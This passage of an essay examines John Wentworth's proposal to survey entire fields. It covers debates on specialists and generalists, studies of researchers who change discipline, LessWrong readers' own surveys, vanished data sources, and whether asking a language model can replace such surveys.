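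Wentworth connected the proposal to his earlier idea by name when a reader asked in the comments about research on broad strategy. He answered that there was room for valuable work on which intermediate goals to pursue, but that polling people about their preferred goals was the wrong way to do it. He recommended reasoning backward from the final goal, looking hard for flaws in the resulting ideas, and adding research in the style of "comprehensive info gathering" to find out what options exist. The aim would be to discover new goals, barriers and unknown unknowns. This method combines surveys with backward reasoning, which helps show what matters in a way a survey alone does not.

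### The dispute over specialization

Wentworth returned to the 100 annual reports from his capital exercise in 2025, in *Orienting Toward Wizard Power*. "Wizard power" is his name for the ability to do things oneself, such as welding, sewing, writing code or editing the genes of bacteria. He contrasts it with "king power", the ability to get other people to do things, which he considers mostly fake because followers leave as soon as the leader goes somewhere they don't want to go. The sessions he would like to see at a weekend conference include building a simple fusion device, reading the entire US government manual, and reading the 100 annual reports. A group of 20 could finish the reports quickly by taking five each, but nobody would have gone through the whole set.

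A commenter from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, liked the general attitude but doubted that it was good advice for most people. Wentworth had written that wizard power is what limits progress toward a cure for aging. The commenter agreed that humanity as a whole needs the technology, but called it absurd to conclude that the best way for one person to help is to learn every relevant science. The commenter thought that specialists should do most of the work, and that broad knowledge mainly helps people decide which fields deserve effort.

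Wentworth replied that he had read a fair amount of aging research and thought that learning all the relevant fields himself was the best way to make a cure more likely. The commenter answered that this might well be true for Wentworth, who is unusually good at acquiring general knowledge and enjoys it. The commenter added that most of the credit for a cure would still go to narrow specialists, and much of the rest to people who used general knowledge to improve the overall strategy.

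Neither of them gave an example of an advance and traced who made it. They were also partly answering different questions. The commenter predicted who will get most of the credit, while Wentworth was talking about what one more person should do. Suppose 990 specialists and 10 generalists work on aging, and each generalist contributes five times as much as each specialist. The specialists would still deserve about 95% of the credit, but the field would gain more from another generalist than from another specialist. So the commenter's prediction could be right without Wentworth's advice being wrong. However, Wentworth offered only his own judgment that the field would gain more from another generalist.

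Other comments on the post show that people who know a subject can supply the unknown unknowns that surveys are supposed to reveal. Wentworth had planned to make himself a tougher toothbrush, and thought he mainly needed basic design skills, some research on bristles and a one-off molding job. A mechanical engineer who had spent two years designing an electric toothbrush replied that factories attach bristles only in huge runs, with minimum orders of 100,000 in about 2010. The engineer's team had made its one working prototype by gluing in bristles from other toothbrushes. Another reader pointed out that brushing hard damages enamel and gums, and that a tougher brush would make this worse.

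This dispute matters less for surveys than it might seem. Learning every science relevant to aging would take years and require much more than recognizing terms. The commenter's more modest use for broad knowledge, choosing between fields, is much closer to what a survey can help with.

### Researchers who change field

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how people do when they bring training from one field into another. It covers all 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at a large US research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the program. After adjusting for grades, test scores and other differences, the researchers found that an average-sized change of subject was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, or 0.8 percentage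 points. Among students who enrolled, it was associated with a graduation rate 10.7% lower at any given time.

If outsiders bring in ideas that specialists lack, some of them should do exceptionally well later. Xiang and colleagues looked for this and found no reliable sign of it. Students who had changed field published about as much as the others, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort for citations. But the team cites research by Hill and colleagues, who found that established scientists who moved to a new research community had less success in publishing and less impact.

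These results count against any general claim that outsiders have an advantage. They count less against Wentworth's narrower claim, because the study covers whole university departments, where most research probably uses established methods. The top fifth of a cohort is also far too large a group to reveal the rare person who starts a new paradigm. And surveying a field requires much less sacrifice than changing fields. A biologist who reads five years of *Nature* titles spends a week of evenings on it and keeps all of their training and contacts.

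Specialized researchers seem to do better by the usual measures. According to *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, when biomedical researchers became more specialized by one standard deviation, their papers received about 25% more citations. This benefit shrank over a career but never became a disadvantage. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that highly productive scientists switched topics less often than their peers in the first 12 years of their careers and more often later on. Early switching may not lower productivity, since young scientists may also leave a topic because the work is going badly. If it does, the early years are a poor time to move between fields, but still a good time to look through a catalogue before choosing a field.

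## How readers received and used the idea

Apart from Wentworth's own reports, nearly all the evidence about what surveys do for people comes from LessWrong readers. Most of them liked the idea, and a few used it for purposes quite unlike the original exercises.

### Comments, curation and the 2020 review

LessWrong's moderators curated the post. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, they choose about three posts a week that they find especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important, and email them to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 by January 2025. The moderator who curated this one liked that it suggests concrete exercises. People do many reasoning exercises quietly by themselves, the moderator wrote, but someone who has surveyed a field will often have material for a good post, which would be useful to other readers and remind them that they could do a survey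 too.

Several readers described surveys of their own. One had gone through the archives of publications by high-IQ societies, a large part of what the forecasting community had published, and most of the research behind guidelines on micronutrients. Skimming several textbooks on knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with storing facts in a form a program can reason with, gave the same reader a much better overview of older practical work in AI. The reader also listed the nine-page paper that introduced Bitcoin, reasoning that 99% of people haven't done even that much reading on the subject.

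Another reader had made a single-page timeline of the years 1600 to 1800 and got a lot of use out of it. The reader also recommended Cochrane and Campbell reviews, which pool the results of many studies and come with readable summaries. A third reader kept switching between areas of mathematics without finishing any textbook. This reader now planned to go through Wikipedia's page on the areas of mathematics and learn a little about the history, objects and main theorems of each.

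Some of these are not surveys in Wentworth's sense. The Bitcoin paper is a single document, and people who make timelines choose which events to include, so their tastes affect what they see. But making a timeline requires putting the material in order, which Wentworth's reading of *Nature* apparently did not.

The comments are weak evidence that surveys work. The readers had apparently done most of these surveys before they saw the post, so the comments are better evidence of who liked the idea than of its results. Readers who try an exercise and find it a waste of time also seldom report it. Nobody can correct for their absence without knowing how many there were, just as Wald could not have done his calculation without the number of planes that did not return.

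LessWrong also holds a yearly review of older posts. Users nominated 400 posts for the 2020 review, and the 121 that received at least one written review went to a final vote on which had made a significant intellectual contribution. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, 211 users cast 2,877 votes, or about 24 per post. Wentworth's post had one review. The reviewer praised its curiosity and scholarship and imagined that posts like it would be prominent in a workbook on reasoning, but was unsure what form of recognition they should get. Users could also donate to a prize fund in support of particular posts. No donor who explained their choice in the comments mentioned the post on surveys, though one gave money for Wentworth's later post on money and knowledge, saying it often came to mind.

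### A month on one researcher's work

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, wrote the most detailed account of applying Wentworth's term. In 2021, Shimi was spending about a month at a time on a single topic. Shimi first called these projects deep dives, then decided that Wentworth's term suited them better and collected the write-ups under the title *Comprehensive Information Gatherings*. The first project was on transformers, the neural network design behind most language models.

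The topic for May 2021 was the work of Alex Turner, another alignment researcher. In *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, Shimi wrote that the goal was to be able to discuss the subject constructively and follow later work, not to master it. Shimi studied Turner's paper on power-seeking, which shows roughly that in environments with certain symmetries, the best way to pursue most goals involves keeping many options open. Shimi also reread *Reframing Impact*, a series of posts on limiting how much an AI system disrupts the world around it. Shimi worked through the paper's theorems in detail but read only one or two of the proofs, sent Turner questions by chat, and then checked the main points with him in calls.

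Shimi could afterwards explain the core of the result and why it was interesting. When Turner sent a new result on the same subject, Shimi understood it well enough to give feedback. Posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, had also given Shimi the wrong impression that Turner worked mainly on measuring impact, and Shimi ended up finding the work on power-seeking more exciting. This supports Wentworth's claim that surveys have different biases from everyday reading, since the posts people see on a forum may not represent a researcher's work.

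Shimi got less out of rereading *Reframing Impact*, having learned most of it the first time. The main discovery was a post Shimi hadn't read before, about choosing a level of impact that lets a system do something useful without losing the benefit of limiting impact. Shimi thought looking for other angles on the subject would have been better. This fits the argument from decreasing marginal returns, although it is one person's experience of one series.

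In the comments, Turner corrected Shimi's claim that the power-seeking result holds for any "well-behaved" distribution over reward functions, which score outcomes and so represent possible goals. Turner said the important part holds for every distribution. Only the results about the formal measure of power require the distribution to be bounded, and Turner admitted that the paper mentioned this only in a footnote. Even after a month of study and calls with the author, Shimi thought the theorem was narrower than it is. People who skim thousands of titles probably make many more mistakes, with no author to correct them.

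Shimi's month was a deep dive by the standard of Wentworth's exercises. Surveying Turner's work by looking at every title and abstract might have taken an evening. Shimi spent a month mostly on two works, went well past the level of recognition, and chose the topic because it was useful for alignment research. Like Wentworth, Shimi wanted to be able to talk sensibly with people about their research. But by mid-2021 the term had widened to cover studying one topic for a month without trying to master it. The success of Shimi's month is therefore evidence for deep dives with help from the author, but provides little evidence about skimming.

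### Sources that disappear

The 2020 reviewer also complained that links in the post had stopped working. A link about the location of oil wells failed because of a problem with the site's domain, and the CIA had moved the *World Factbook* to a new address without redirecting the old one.

The loss of Quantopian was more serious for anyone who wanted to repeat the capital exercise. Quantopian let amateur investors write trading algorithms that it could license for its own fund, and the data Wentworth used was part of that service. The Business of Business reported that Quantopian's investment strategy had not produced results for at least two years, and that in February 2020, the month of Wentworth's post, the company announced it would return investors' money. Campanelli's *Quantopian shuts its doors, co-founders join Robinhood* reported that the community platform would close on 14 November,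 nine months after the post.

One replacement is EDGAR, a free database where the US Securities and Exchange Commission publishes companies' annual reports. The Commission also offers figures from their financial statements as bulk downloads. A person could still use these to rank thousands of companies, though they might have to calculate non-financial assets themselves. Ranking by property, plant and equipment would be simpler, and it would suit a question about physical capital better because it leaves out patents and goodwill.

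Klepper (2026), in *CIA ends publication of its popular World Factbook reference tool*, reported that the CIA gave no reason for ending the *Factbook* in February 2026, though its director had promised to end programs that did not advance the agency's core missions. Kaur (2026), in *CIA terminates World Factbook, overthrowing reference regime*, describes a class of sixth-graders who tried to use it to compare the economies of Honduras, El Salvador and Nicaragua and found a closure notice instead.

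*Spotlighting The World Factbook as We Bid a Fond Farewell* (Willison, 2026) pointed out that the agency also removed the archived editions from its site and redirected every page to the notice. The $11 paper edition on Wentworth's to-do list has outlasted the website, and anyone with a copy of the text may republish it, since it has always been in the public domain.

Losing a source makes a finished survey harder to repeat when the knowledge goes out of date, and harder for other people to check or copy, but it does not undo the survey.

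### Asking a language model instead

In May 2025 Parker Conley published a list of reference works on LessWrong, sorted by subject, and cited Wentworth's post on the benefits of engaging with many fields. The list includes timelines, maps, encyclopedias and course outlines. Conley accepted works that seemed useful and interesting for getting oriented in a field, and invited readers to suggest more. One reader called the list garbage and found nothing useful in it. Conley agreed that nobody can learn a subject from reference works alone, and referred the reader to Wentworth's post for an explanation of their uses.

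A moderator curated the list in 2025, while admitting that it seemed a little odd to recommend lists when people could ask a language model most such questions. The moderator saw some value in works made by people, and noted that the list included things models were not yet making, such as some of the visualizations. Models have improved a great deal since then. The moderator also liked to give a model a reference work as context before asking it for tutoring.

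Conley stopped updating the list on 1 May 2026, having concluded that asking a language model was now the best way to find reference works. Conley advised pasting the list's entire page into a model and asking for more works on a given subject, so that the model has dozens of examples of what Conley considers a good reference work.

Conley was handing only the search for a source to a model. A person could also have the model summarize the source, or skip the survey and ask a model questions as they come up. Wentworth's reasons for surveying apply differently in each case.

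| Benefit of a survey | A model finds the source and the person reads it | A model summarizes the source | The person only asks questions as they come up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown unknowns | Kept | Rare topics mostly lost | Only those related to a question |
| Early lessons in many fields | Kept | Probably shallower | Only in fields the person asks about |
| Sense of where effort goes | Kept | Better, if the model counts every item | Available on request |
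| Biases one can guess at | Kept, if the source already existed | Harder to guess | Harder to guess |
| Enjoyment | Kept | A matter of taste | A matter of taste |
| Lasting value | Kept | Uncertain | Uncertain |

A person loses little by having a model search for a source, because they still go through the whole source themselves. This works best when the source already exists, such as a journal or an encyclopedia. If the model instead generates a new list of topics, the list may depend on what the person has told it about themselves, as a recommendation system's output does. Conley's method also requires the person to name a subject, whereas someone browsing the original list might notice a heading they would never have thought to ask about.

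Summaries lose more information. If a model sorted the roughly 4,250 research papers in five years of *Nature* into 50 topics and described each topic in a paragraph, the average topic would contain 85 papers. A subject with only four papers would probably be merged into a larger topic, and the reader would not know it had been there. The summary would be better than a quick reading for estimating where research effort goes, since the model could count every paper.

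Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, tested whether people learn less from a language model's summaries than from looking things up. In seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants, people who had learned about a topic from a model reported shallower knowledge than people who had used ordinary web search. The researchers predicted this difference even when the core facts were the same, because web search requires people to find the information and put it together themselves.

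One of the experiments had 1,501 people rate advice written by others, rather than relying on the learners' own impressions. The raters did not know how the writers had researched the advice. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), they found advice based on model use less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

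These results matter more for a project like Shimi's than for a survey. The researchers concluded that models may be less useful for learning how to do things, but reading thousands of titles doesn't teach that either. The participants may also have been less interested than someone who surveys a field for fun. They were paid regardless of how good their advice was, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*.

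A reader can also use a language model without skipping any titles. Instead of waiting for an acronym to recur before looking it up, Wentworth could now paste in a month of *Nature* titles, about 70 research papers, and ask for a one-line explanation of every technical term. The model could also point out ordinary-looking terms with a special meaning, such as "central office".

The most serious alternative to surveying a field is to ask questions only as they come up, because an AI model can supply terms people don't know. Someone playing Proset, a card game with colored dots, could describe the rules to a current model and learn that linear algebra solves it, which a survey would probably not have taught them. The model is less help to people who don't realize they have a question. A student who asks which courses would suit them will get suggestions based on the interests they describe,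 but the full catalogue also includes courses they would never have described.

In *Beyond Search*, a study of web browsing, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found that people visited a broader set of websites after they started using language models, and that they often combined the models with ordinary search. This is some evidence against the worry that people will accept a model's answer and look no further. But a broader set of websites does not necessarily mean a broader set of subjects, since someone can visit 30 websites about a single question.
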